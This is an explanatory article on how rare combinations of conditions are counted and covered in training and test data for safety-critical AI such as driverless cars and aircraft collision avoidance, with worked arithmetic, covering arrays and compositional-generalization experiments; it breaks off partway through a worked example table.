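# Rare combinations of situations in AI training and test data, and whether coverage is the main limit on reliability

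## Rare combinations of situations and why they multiply

A rare combination is a situation that a system seldom encounters because it requires several conditions to hold at once, even if each condition is ordinary by itself. Such situations matter most where an AI system's mistake can hurt someone, as in driverless cars, aircraft collision warning and the reading of medical images. Engineers build these systems largely by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training data. They then measure the model's errors on a separate collection, the test data. Both collections are finite, so a rare combination can be missing from both. The model then encounters it for the first time in use, and the test results don't show how the model will handle it.

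### Counting the combinations

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a stopped school bus at dusk, in heavy rain, on an undivided two-lane road, while a child waits at the kerb. Each condition that can vary is a factor, and each factor has a value. Weather is a factor, for example, and its value here is heavy rain. The other values are dusk for the light, a stopped school bus for the vehicle ahead, undivided for the road type, and a child for the nearest person. An engineer could bring the number of factors to ten by adding traffic density, road surface condition, the speed of the car behind, street lighting, and whether someone is directing traffic by hand. A combination is one choice of value for each of several factors.

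Suppose that each of the ten factors has five possible values (weather, for example, could be clear, light rain, heavy rain, fog or snow). There are 5^10, or 9,765,625, full combinations, which set a value for all ten factors. Combinations of only two or three factors are far fewer. There are 45 ways to choose two factors out of ten and 25 ways to set their values, which gives 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, such as heavy rain with a stopped school bus. For three factors, there are 120 × 125 = 15,000 triples. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the general formula v^t × C(n,t) for the number of combinations of t factors, where n is the total number of factors, v is the number of values each can take, and C(n,t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n.

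| | Ten factors | Eleven factors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,125 | 1,375 |
| Triples | 15,000 | 20,625 |
| Full combinations | 9,765,625 | 48,828,125 |

Adding an eleventh factor to ten others, each with five values, creates 250 new pairs of values and 5,625 new triples. It also creates 39 million new full combinations, because each existing one now comes in five versions. A single scene with ten factors contains 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a short list of well-chosen scenes, which testers call a covering array, can include every pair.

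If failures came only from combinations of two or three factors, the millions of possible combinations would hardly matter. NIST reports that in ordinary software one or two factors cause most failures, and that it has never seen a failure that needed more than six. These findings need to be checked before they are applied to learned models. NIST also points out that older methods for ultra-reliable software depend on measuring which parts of the code the tests run, and that such measures do not apply to neural networks.

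### What a dataset covers

Dataset coverage is the share of the relevant combinations that a dataset contains. A dataset can have many examples and still cover few combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The paper divides the system's five input variables into bins, with 100 for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds left until closest approach, and 9 for the previous advice. This gives 55,296,000 combinations. The scenarios hold the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, and the paper sets aside the previous advice, which leaves 192,000.

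Stefani and colleagues compared this grid with 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier projects. The rows covered 6,455 combinations, or 3.36%, with roughly 300 rows per covered combination on average. They then removed encounters that could not end in a collision, such as those between aircraft already moving apart or too far apart in height to meet in the time left. That reduced the grid to 76,416 combinations and coverage to 2.62%. Nobody had designed the earlier scenarios for coverage, so the low figure is unsurprising, but it shows that a large dataset can cover few of the possible combinations. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if it has at least one example, and they call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety".

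A coverage figure also depends on how finely situations are divided. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 states by activity alone. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Under a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples. But each dataset held only about 1,500 to 1,700 short recordings, and any small dataset will look sparse if it is divided finely enough.

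Engineers reduce the problem by limiting where and when a system runs. The conditions in which its makers intend it to work are called its operational design domain. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard definition from SAE, the automotive engineers' society, which includes restrictions on place, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, Tesla limits the operating hours of its robotaxi service in Austin, and recently extended the closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). In the ten-factor example, excluding one of the five values for light reduces the number of combinations from 9,765,625 to 7,812,500, which is still more than any fleet will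 ever record in full.

Even when a vehicle is restricted to certain conditions, those conditions can change during a trip. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions the vehicle may actually encounter, and notes that the second is often broader.

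### How often a combination occurs

Some combinations are much rarer than others. If three independent conditions each hold in 1% of scenes, all three hold in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of scenes, or one in a million. A dataset of a million randomly recorded scenes has about a 37% chance of containing no example of that combination. A fleet that passes through ten million scenes a day will meet it about ten times a day.

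The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of what a system meets. The size of that share depends on the threshold for counting a situation as rare. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company, for eleven kinds of difficult scenes, including construction zones, cyclists, and debris such as animals or furniture. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) uses a much looser threshold and counts everything outside the most common 80% of driving. This includes all night driving, since 88% of scenes take place by day. "The long tail" can therefore mean one scene in eight or one mile in three thousand, and claims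 about it are hard to compare without knowing the threshold.

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the conditions are independent, which they seldom are in practice. Heavy rain, for example, causes flooding. If each occurred in 1% of scenes and they were unrelated, they would occur together in one scene in 10,000. If half of all flooded scenes also had heavy rain, they would occur together in one scene in 200, fifty times as often. Dependence can also make a combination rarer, sometimes to the point that it never occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, remarks that nobody expects skiers in hot, dry regions.

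Multiplying the overall rates of two factors can underestimate how often one combination occurs and overestimate another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use an illustrative table in which 40% of driving is urban and 60% is on highways. The weather is bad for 37.5% of the urban driving and 25% of the highway driving, which makes 30% of all driving. Multiplying the overall rates gives 12% for urban driving in bad weather and 18% for highway driving in bad weather, but the correct figure is 15% for each.

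Dependence between conditions affects the risk of harm as well as the number of likely combinations. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of rain, which both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. An analyst who treats these two effects as unrelated will underestimate the risk of a collision. Dependence can also leave gaps in training data. If floods in the recordings nearly always come with rain, the recordings will contain hardly any examples of a street flooded on a dry day, such as after a water main bursts.

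Filling every cell of the grid equally is reasonable for finding failures, but it makes the test data a poor measure of everyday error. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. With the real ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, the accuracy is 90.7%. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) therefore treats representativeness (the right frequencies) and completeness (all the relevant combinations) as separate requirements. It checks frequencies first, because any data that engineers add to correct them also changes which combinations are present.

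### The list of factors is never complete

This arithmetic starts from a list of factors that someone wrote down. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch consider it "practically impossible" to determine every relevant property of the world in which a car drives. Their example is the electric scooter, which the people who assembled many of the older datasets did not foresee. A model trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, although the rider moves much faster. A coverage report on those datasets would not have revealed the gap, because it could only count values on the list.

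Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a more recent case, in which Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one of them had driven into an active emergency. Whether Zoox had smoke on its list is not public. In the count above, suppose a dataset contained all 9,765,625 combinations of ten factors, but an unnoticed eleventh factor with five possible values was always the same. The dataset would cover only a fifth of the real total, while its owners would report 100%.

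### Missing data or something else

People who build and study these systems disagree about what this means for reliability. Some think systems fail because the data lacks the situation, so finding or simulating the missing scenes will make them more reliable. Others think many failures would persist however much of this data was added, because the cause is what the model learned from the examples it had, or a part of the system that does not learn from examples at all. They can also argue that complete coverage is unattainable, so a system that needs it will never be safe, and that a useful model must handle unseen combinations of familiar parts, an ability researchers call compositional generalization. Those who favor more data can reply that people often blame the design before anyone has tried adding the data.

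An experiment can test whether a particular failure comes from missing coverage. Engineers add examples of the missing combinations to the training data, change nothing else, and test again on fresh examples of the same combinations. If the failure goes away, it was coverage-limited. If it stays, and the new examples were numerous and correctly labelled, something else was probably the cause.

It is hard to add examples of a missing combination and change nothing else, because the dataset also grows, and a model may improve from the extra volume alone. A careful experimenter therefore trains a second copy of the model on the same amount of randomly chosen data. *OpenLongTail* (2026), a study of synthetic driving scenes, includes 10,000 randomly sampled trajectories among the additions it compares. The experimenter must also guess correctly which combination was missing. CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战*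 (2026), which carries the driver-assistance company Mobileye's own account of its methods, describes one way to do this. Software finds a repeated failure, such as an undetected object on the road, and proposes a cause, perhaps that low objects blend into the surface. It then searches the archive for similar scenes and checks whether the model fails on those too before selecting new training examples. Mobileye sells these tools, but the order of steps is sound.

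Even where nobody has run the experiment, error rates can suggest whether coverage is the main limit. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as (1 − B) × A₁ + B × A₂, where B is the share of use that falls in poorly covered situations, A₁ is the accuracy in well-covered situations and A₂ is the accuracy in poorly covered ones. With B at 10%, A₁ at 99% and A₂ at 80%, overall accuracy is 97.1%, and most of the errors come from poorly covered situations. If A₁ is low, adding more rare situations to the data will not raise it.

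Clean experiments are seldom possible with deployed products. A company that recalls its robotaxis may change several things in one release, and outsiders then have to weigh other causes that could have produced the same failure. The first is what the model learned from its data. It may rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the world. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pasted a guitar over a photograph of a monkey and the model detected a person. They add that two models with equal test scores can have quite different hidden weaknesses.

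A system can fail to prioritize its goals correctly even when its perception works. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the example of a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A car may recognize both the officer and the light and still lack a rule for which to obey. Lack of memory is a separate cause of failure. When a pedestrian steps behind a parked van, she disappears from the current image, and a system that keeps no record of the previous seconds loses track of her, no matter how many pedestrians were in its training data.

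What the sensors can detect also limits reliability. The Los Angeles Times reports that Elon Musk attributed Tesla's closing time in Austin to the difficulty of avoiding "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". The difficulty could come from too few kittens in the data or, equally, from too little contrast in the image, in which case more examples would teach the model little. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) asserts that cameras alone "aren't enough", though Waymo has an interest in saying so because its cars carry several kinds of sensor. More camera footage could not settle the claim by itself if the footage never shows the object.

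Failures can also come from remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a driverless car at the car's request. That person can be slow or wrong, or can permit something the car would have refused. Streetsblog USA argues for fixed limits on what such helpers may authorize. Software updates are another possible cause. If a car handled a situation last month and mishandles it after a new release, the release is the first thing to check.

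## Datasets built to cover every pair of conditions

Software testers have long used covering arrays, short lists of cases that include every pair or triple of values. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), four Bosch researchers, including Gladisch and Heinzemann, used the method to decide which images a dataset for testing a car's perception should contain. Researchers at Virginia Tech, NIST and the German Aerospace Center have since applied related methods to training data and to aircraft, with mixed results.

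### A covering array built by hand

A list of scenes has t-way coverage if, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one scene. When t = 2, this is called pairwise coverage.

Take four factors with three values each: light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, fog), road (straight, curve, junction) and nearest person (adult, child, cyclist). They form 81 full combinations. There are six ways to choose two of the factors and nine pairs of values for each choice, which makes 54 pairs. One scene contains six pairs, so no list shorter than nine scenes can hold them all. Nine are enough:

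| Light | Weather | Road | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | clear | straight | adult |
| day | rain | curve | cyclist |
| day | fog | junction | child |
| dusk | clear | curve | child |
| dusk | rain | junction | adult |
| dusk | fog | straight | cyclist |
| night | clear | junction | cyclist |
| night | rain | straight | child |
| night | fog | curve | adult |

The table numbers each factor's values 0, 1 and 2 in the order given above, and its first two columns contain all nine pairs of light and weather. The road number is the remainder when light plus weather is divided by 3, and the person number is the remainder when light plus twice weather is divided by 3. For a foggy night (2 and 2), the sums are 4 and 6, so the road number is 1, a curve, and the person number is 0, an adult. Any two numbers in a row determine the other two, so no pair can occur in two rows. Each of the nine rows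 contains six pairs, so the table covers all 54.

The table is much less complete for triples, since its nine rows contain only 36 of the 108 possible ones. For example, rain at dusk appears only with an adult at a junction, so no row has a child in rain at dusk.

The number of rows needed to cover every pair grows slowly as factors are added. If each factor has three values, a random row has a one-in-nine chance of containing any given pair of values, so each new row removes on average a ninth of the pairs still missing. Ten factors have 405 pairs, and after 51 random rows the expected number still missing falls below one, so at least one list of 51 rows must cover every pair. By the same argument, 64 rows are enough for the 1,710 pairs of twenty factors, and 76 are enough for forty factors. Each doubling of the factors adds about twelve rows, while the number of full combinations rises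 from 59,049 to 3.5 billion and then to about 12 quintillion. Carefully constructed lists need fewer rows than random ones. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give the general rule that, for a fixed combination size t and a fixed number of values per factor, the length of the list grows with the logarithm of the number of factors.

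### What Bosch generated and what it found missing

The Bosch team started from a domain model, a table in which an expert lists the factors that matter and their possible values. Their example comes from a European crash-safety test in which a child walks into the road at a junction with traffic lights. Seven factors, such as time of day, fog and the state of the street, describe the surroundings, and three more describe the person, including how strongly the person stands out from the background. The ten factors allow 11,520 combinations.

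The expert can then add constraints, which exclude combinations that cannot occur or that lie outside the operational design domain. One constraint, included for illustration, was that a wet or icy street always shows reflections. Wet and icy are two of the five street conditions, and half of the combinations with either had no reflections. The constraint therefore removes a fifth of all combinations, leaving 9,216, but only two of the 323 pairs.

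Without constraints to exclude impossible pairs, a coverage report would list scenes that nobody can film as missing. But it is hard to know which absent pairs are impossible. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) reports many empty pairs of class and attribute in a bird dataset with 312 attributes, and warns that some may reflect real incompatibility rather than a harmful gap. An expert may also wrongly exclude a pair that is possible, and the coverage report will not reveal the mistake.

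An open-source program, PICT, generated the lists of scenes:

| Combinations covered | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 21 |
| Triples | 73 |
| Four factors | 210 |
| Five factors | 544 |
| Six factors | 1,224 |
| All ten factors | 9,216 |

The pairwise list is close to the minimum length, because pairing each of five street conditions with each of four times of day already takes 20 scenes. Each entry only describes a scene, which someone still has to film or simulate. Gladisch and colleagues note that a single description may need many images, especially for training.

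Eight scenes the team had already defined covered only 175 of the 321 remaining pairs (54.5%), and PICT had to add 15 more scenes to cover the rest. Random collection would have filled the gaps slowly. In repeated trials, 21 randomly drawn scenes missed about 28 pairs, 50 missed about three, and it took around 100 to cover every pair most of the time.

A larger model of roads and lanes, with 15 factors and 1.8 trillion combinations, needed 420 scenes to cover every pair. The team then added road friction, with four values, to simulate a factor that had been overlooked. If all 420 scenes had normal friction, the set needed 63 more. When friction varied at random across those scenes, nine out of ten trials needed no new scenes and the other needed one. So overlooking a factor does little damage to pairwise coverage if that factor happened to vary during data collection.

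The team analysed Cityscapes, a public collection of urban street images. It lacked detailed records of conditions such as weather, so they used its 34 labelled classes as factors, each either present in an image or absent. These factors give 2,244 possible pairs of values, which 13 well-chosen images could cover. The 2,307 training images covered 89.8% of the pairs, and the 464 validation images, which developers use to check a model during training, covered 82.9%.

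Most of the pairs missing from the training images reflect the labels rather than the street scenes. The labels for the recording car and for areas to ignore were present in every image, and the licence-plate label was present in none. These three labels account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and without them coverage would be about 98%. The validation images had a more serious gap because none showed a tunnel. An Audi dataset of 10,557 images with 38 classes reached 96.4% coverage, with rain dirt and speed bumps among the classes that had the most missing pairs.

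These percentages don't show how well either dataset covers weather or light. The Bosch experiments also didn't measure a model's errors before and after filling the gaps, so they show that gaps exist and are easy to list, but not that the gaps cause failures.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Testing all t-way combinations is enough only if no failure requires more than t conditions together. A model that fails on a child at dusk in the rain but handles every pair of those conditions would pass all nine tests in the table above.

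The evidence for low values of t comes from ordinary software, where, as described earlier, one or two factors cause most failures. Gladisch and colleagues rely on a 2004 analysis by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, and give spacecraft and medical software as examples. If NIST's observed maximum of six factors also held for perception, 1,224 scenes would be enough for the example of the child at the junction.

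There are reasons to doubt that it holds. A programmer writes conditions into code one at a time, and a program usually reaches a fault that needs six of them only after several separate checks. A neural network computes its output from all its inputs at once, and nothing in its design limits how many conditions can matter together. Lanus and Freeman also point out that problems in which a single feature predicts the answer generally don't need machine learning, so engineers tend to use it where combinations matter most.

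Another difference is that the same input to ordinary software usually triggers the same fault every time, whereas a perception model may detect a child in one rainy scene at dusk and miss her in another with identical entries in the table. This can happen because the images differ in ways the table does not record, so one success per combination is weak evidence that the model handles that combination reliably.

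Comparable fault data for learned models would help, but Lanus and Freeman wrote in May 2025 that they knew of nobody who had used combinatorial methods to identify the conditions behind these models' failures. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) prefer triples to pairs when testing neural networks because triples give more varied tests. That is a sensible reason to choose triples (t = 3), but it doesn't rule out failures that depend on four or more conditions.

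### Comparing the training data with the test data

Coverage as defined so far compares a dataset with everything on the list. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that compares two datasets. Set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from the other. If the test data contains 200 pairs and 30 of them never occur in the training data, the set-difference coverage is 30/200, or 15%. A value of zero means that the training data includes every pair in the test data.

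*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) compares aerial images of aircraft from southern and northern California. A model trained on the southern images did worse in the north, while a model trained on the northern images did not do worse in the south. The southern data contained 88% of the pairs of conditions in the northern data, and the northern data contained 98% of those in the southern data. This is consistent with missing pairs making a model less reliable, though the two regions may differ in many other ways.

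A follow-up came closer to a proper test of whether coverage was the limit. According to Lanus and Freeman, researchers retrained a model on its original data plus a few images from the new region, chosen because they contained missing pairs. It became more accurate than a model given the same number of randomly chosen images, so the difference wasn't due to the amount of added data.

The same group later removed combinations on purpose. They trained a series of models from scratch, each without one combination, using the same amount of data and the same training settings, and tested them all on one set containing every combination. On satellite images, removing combinations that involved the landscape type, the hour of day or the image resolution changed both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct. Removing combinations that involved the camera's maximum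 viewing angle made no significant difference to either. Giving every factor equal weight in a coverage report would make a gap in viewing angles look as serious as a gap in landscapes.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit itself, whether its shape has a closed loop, how much ink it uses, and which of 25 regions it falls into in the output of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, so similar images end up close together. The researchers counted an image as covered if all six pairs of its factor values had occurred in training.

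| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The network reached 99% accuracy on upright digits. At every angle it did worse on uncovered images, so the measure does identify hard cases. Cody and colleagues present this as an answer to Li and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that coverage of a network's internal structure does not track its errors. But as accuracy falls, the share of training pairs absent from the test rises steadily, while the share of test pairs absent from training stays between 5% and 10%. If missing training data explained the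 errors, one would expect the second share to rise. The correlation also disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder region, the only factor that depends much on rotation.

The low accuracy on covered images is even harder to explain by missing pairs. When images were rotated 90 degrees, the network recognized only 21% of those whose pairs had all occurred in training, and these covered images accounted for about two thirds of its errors. The pairs did not include rotation as a factor. If they had, every rotated image would have counted as uncovered, and the same failures would have looked like a lack of data.

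Cody and colleagues also tried filling the gaps. When they trained a network on three angles instead of one, the number of uncovered test images fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. However, this network had a third more training data, and one of the added angles was also in the test. In a separate experiment, they trained the upright-digit network further on rotated images. Using only images that contained missing pairs brought no improvement, and mixing them into a random sample made the result worse. Sampling more broadly from the autoencoder regions where those images lay did help.

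This seems to contradict the aircraft result. The paper suggests that images with missing pairs may be odd cases, and that training on them might not improve average accuracy. The experiment measured only average accuracy, not accuracy on the missing pairs, so it doesn't settle whether a lack of coverage caused the failures on those pairs. It does count against the assumption that an engineer can improve a model simply by collecting images of the missing pairs.

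Dola and colleagues learn the factors from existing images instead of writing them by hand. They train a type of autoencoder on the images, divide each of its internal dimensions into intervals of equal probability, and build a covering array over those intervals. The autoencoder then turns each row of the array into a new test image. To get rare images, they restrict the array to improbable parts of the space. They report finding 6.5 times as many faults as an earlier generator did. The method can discover variation that nobody named, but only if it is present in the training images. If those images contain no electric scooters, nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to learn a dimension for them.

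### Why one example may not be enough

In software testing, it is reasonable to count a combination as covered after one appearance, because a single occurrence of the trigger is enough to expose a fault. But a learned model adjusts its parameters through repetition, so one example among thousands may hardly change them.

Lanus, Lee and Freeman mention a classifier that was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but learned to detect snow, because its data lacked huskies in snow. Suppose the training set instead had 990 wolves and 10 huskies in snow, and 10 wolves and 990 huskies on grass. All four pairs of animal and background are present, so pairwise coverage is 100%. The rule "snow means wolf" is still right 99% of the time, so learning to recognize the animals themselves would improve training accuracy by at most one percentage point.

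Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), a team from Virginia Tech and NIST, developed ways to measure how often each combination occurs in training data. In a pilot study on one open-source dataset with several classical learning algorithms, they then examined how skew, an uneven spread of those frequencies, affects a model. Accuracy rose with skew in some cases and fell in others. Standard methods for ranking which features matter to a model did not predict where skew would have an effect. Adding data did not always remove the effect.

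The last result matters most for reliability because a company that collects ten times as much data in the same proportions keeps the same skew. Accuracy sometimes rose, which makes sense because skew towards a difficult combination gives the model more examples of it to learn from. The evidence is limited to one dataset and older algorithms, and large neural networks may behave differently. Still, anyone who cites a pairwise coverage figure for training data should also report how many examples of each pair the data contains.

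### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes coverage in its guidance for certifying machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper, quoted by Stefani and colleagues, calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. EASA suggests dividing these conditions into small cells but does not specify how complete the coverage must be. In a 2023 project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, the agency checked that each cell held enough examples, but it used only two categorical factors in the demonstration and judged the result by eye.

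Stefani and colleagues take the strictest reading and require at least one test for every cell that could matter. Their grid uses full combinations, so they don't have to assume how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. Unlike covering arrays, full grids grow rapidly, and most of the method is about reducing the grid before testing starts.

Engineers first merge related factors, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. Next they work out which factors depend on each other, and whether physics determines the relationship or they can only estimate it from data. Physical relationships let them delete impossible combinations outright. Estimated relationships show only that a combination is improbable, and deleting it requires the regulator's consent. The engineers then divide each remaining factor into ranges, with finer ones where safety is more sensitive, and compare the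 resulting grid with the tests they have already run. They add tests for the missing combinations until none remain.

In the collision-avoidance example from the previous section, physics limits which encounters can become dangerous. Two aircraft count as too close if their heights differ by less than 100 feet when they pass. The other aircraft flies level, and the system's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left before they pass, only height differences up to 100 + 53τ feet can end in a conflict. That limit is about 630 feet at ten seconds, and beyond 26 seconds it covers the whole 1,500-foot range. A separate rule deletes encounters between aircraft already moving apart.

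The paper claims that this reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but only the height limit allows for the worst manoeuvre the aircraft could make. The rule about aircraft moving apart assumes that they will keep doing so. A faulty network could direct a pilot who is safely descending away from traffic to climb back towards it, and the required tests would not include that encounter.

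Simplifying the problem removed far more cells than applying the physical rules did. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice removed 99.7% of the original cells, and the physical rules then removed 60% of the rest. If the other aircraft could again have 32 vertical speeds, there would be about 6.1 million cells before the physical rules were applied, instead of 192,000. The method is designed for many dimensions, but only three vary in the example. The example also doesn't merge factors or use the statistical estimates, which larger cases would depend on, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept.

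Filling every cell of the grid would still leave the model's behaviour largely unproved. A cell counts as filled after one test, even if the model's advice was wrong, and a network may respond differently to two neighbouring points in the same cell. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest deliberately introducing faults to see whether the tests catch them.

The method also takes the list of factors as given. Tests could cover 100% of the VerticalCAS grid without including a late pilot response or a wrong reading from an altitude sensor, because neither is among the grid's variables.

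## Vision models trained on part of a grid of combinations

Compositional generalization can make it unnecessary to fill some of the empty cells in the grid that coverage methods treat as gaps. For example, a model trained on red squares and blue circles may recognize a red circle the first time one appears. The better a model generalizes in this way, the fewer combinations its training data must contain.

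Simple images are useful for measuring the effect of coverage because researchers can decide exactly which combinations the model sees. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on part of a grid of combinations and tested them on the rest. They varied the number of images separately from the number of combinations.

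### How the grid experiments work

Two attributes with n values each form an n × n grid. The training data contains k combinations for each value, and the test uses all the others. With ten digits, ten colours and k = 4, the model trains on 40 combinations and the test covers the remaining 60. The training cells form a diagonal band. The first digit comes in colours 1 to 4, the second in colours 2 to 5, and so on, wrapping round at the edge of the grid. Every value therefore appears equally often in training, and no test image contains a new value. Each cell holds many images, which differ in unlabelled features such as position or background.

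Uselis and colleagues used several image collections. dSprites has flat hearts in six sizes and six orientations, and 3DShapes has solid objects in eight sizes and eight colours. Colored-MNIST has ten handwritten digits in ten colours, and PUG has 60 kinds of animal against 60 backgrounds. They also made FSprites, a set of abstract outlines, and repeated the main tests on MPI3D, which contains photographs of real objects.

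The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch, with one output layer for each attribute. To give the models the best chance of success, they reported the version from the point in training where accuracy on the test combinations was highest. An engineer with no examples of the missing combinations could not choose this way, so the reported accuracies are somewhat higher than they would be in practice.

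### More images or more combinations

In the smallest setting, with n = 3 and k = 2, the network was almost always right about combinations it had seen. On unseen combinations, accuracy fell by 27% to 95%, although in every dataset accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less. Digit recognition accuracy on Colored-MNIST fell by around 78%, which leaves it near 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits.

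A score below chance suggests that the network learned something misleading, and the layout of the grid suggests that this was a link between colour and digit. Each of the three colours occurs in training with two of the digits and never with the third, so a network can treat the colour as evidence against the third digit and be right on every training image. In the test, every image of that colour shows the digit that such a network has learned to rule out. The missing combinations created this spurious correlation, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the failure.

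The team then added images without adding combinations, going from 7,500 to 30,000 images for 3DShapes and Colored-MNIST, and up to 120,000 for dSprites and FSprites. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones. But this experiment used k = 1, which makes it a weak test of data volume. If each digit comes in only one colour, the digit label and the colour label carry the same information, and no number of such images can separate them. The version with MPI3D photographs is a fairer test because it used k = 2, and more images did not help there either.

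Adding combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues give results for Colored-MNIST with 60,000 training images in each case, for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, a newer type of network:

| Combinations in training | Images per combination | ResNet-50, unseen combinations | Transformer, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 1,500 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 750 | 95.1% | 94.5% |

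Halving the images per combination while doubling the number of combinations removed most of the errors. FSprites was harder: with 13 of 14 combinations per value in training, ResNet-50 reached only 80.1% accuracy on the combinations left out of training.

Accuracy on unseen combinations also rose with n when k stayed fixed, even though the same k is a smaller share of a larger grid. It likewise rose with n when only one combination per value was missing and the total number of images stayed the same. In that case, part of the reason may be that the misleading pattern becomes less useful as the grid grows. Ruling out one digit in three improves a guess from 33% to 50%, while ruling out one in ten improves it only from 10% to 11%.

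### Three phases of feature learning

Uselis and colleagues examined the networks' features, the numbers a network computes from an image just before its output layers, to see what had changed inside the networks. They trained a new classifier on these features using images of every combination. If the new classifier succeeds where the original one fails, the features contain the necessary information and the original classifier uses it incorrectly.

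When training included less than about 10% of the combinations, the fresh classifier stayed below 80% accuracy, and the original did no better than guessing on unseen combinations. Between roughly 25% and 75%, the fresh classifier reached 100% and the original reached 60% to 80%. The networks in this range had learned to distinguish the values, but the original classifier got some new combinations wrong because their features fell outside the regions it had learned to match with the correct values.

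Above 75%, the features became close to additive, meaning that the vector for a combination such as a red triangle was roughly the vector for red plus the vector for triangle. Such sums accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the features. The vectors for one attribute were also nearly perpendicular to those for the other, so changing an object's colour had little effect on the features that encoded its shape. Accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most of the datasets.

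Coverage, additivity and accuracy all rose together in these experiments, but that doesn't show that additivity caused the accuracy. In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same team (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) derives that a model under standard training can generalize to unseen combinations only if its features are additive and perpendicular. The team also finds that large pretrained models have this structure only partly, and that models with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

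### Why two combinations per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues prove that if features are exactly additive, k = 2 is enough to classify every unseen combination correctly. A 4 × 4 grid of colours and shapes shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a feature is a single number, with red = 1, blue = 4, green = 6, yellow = 9, square = 20, circle = 30, triangle = 50 and star = 70. The learner doesn't know these values and sees only the sums in eight of the cells:

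| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 21 | 31 | ? | ? |
| Blue | ? | 34 | 54 | ? |
| Green | ? | ? | 56 | 76 |
| Yellow | 29 | ? | ? | 79 |

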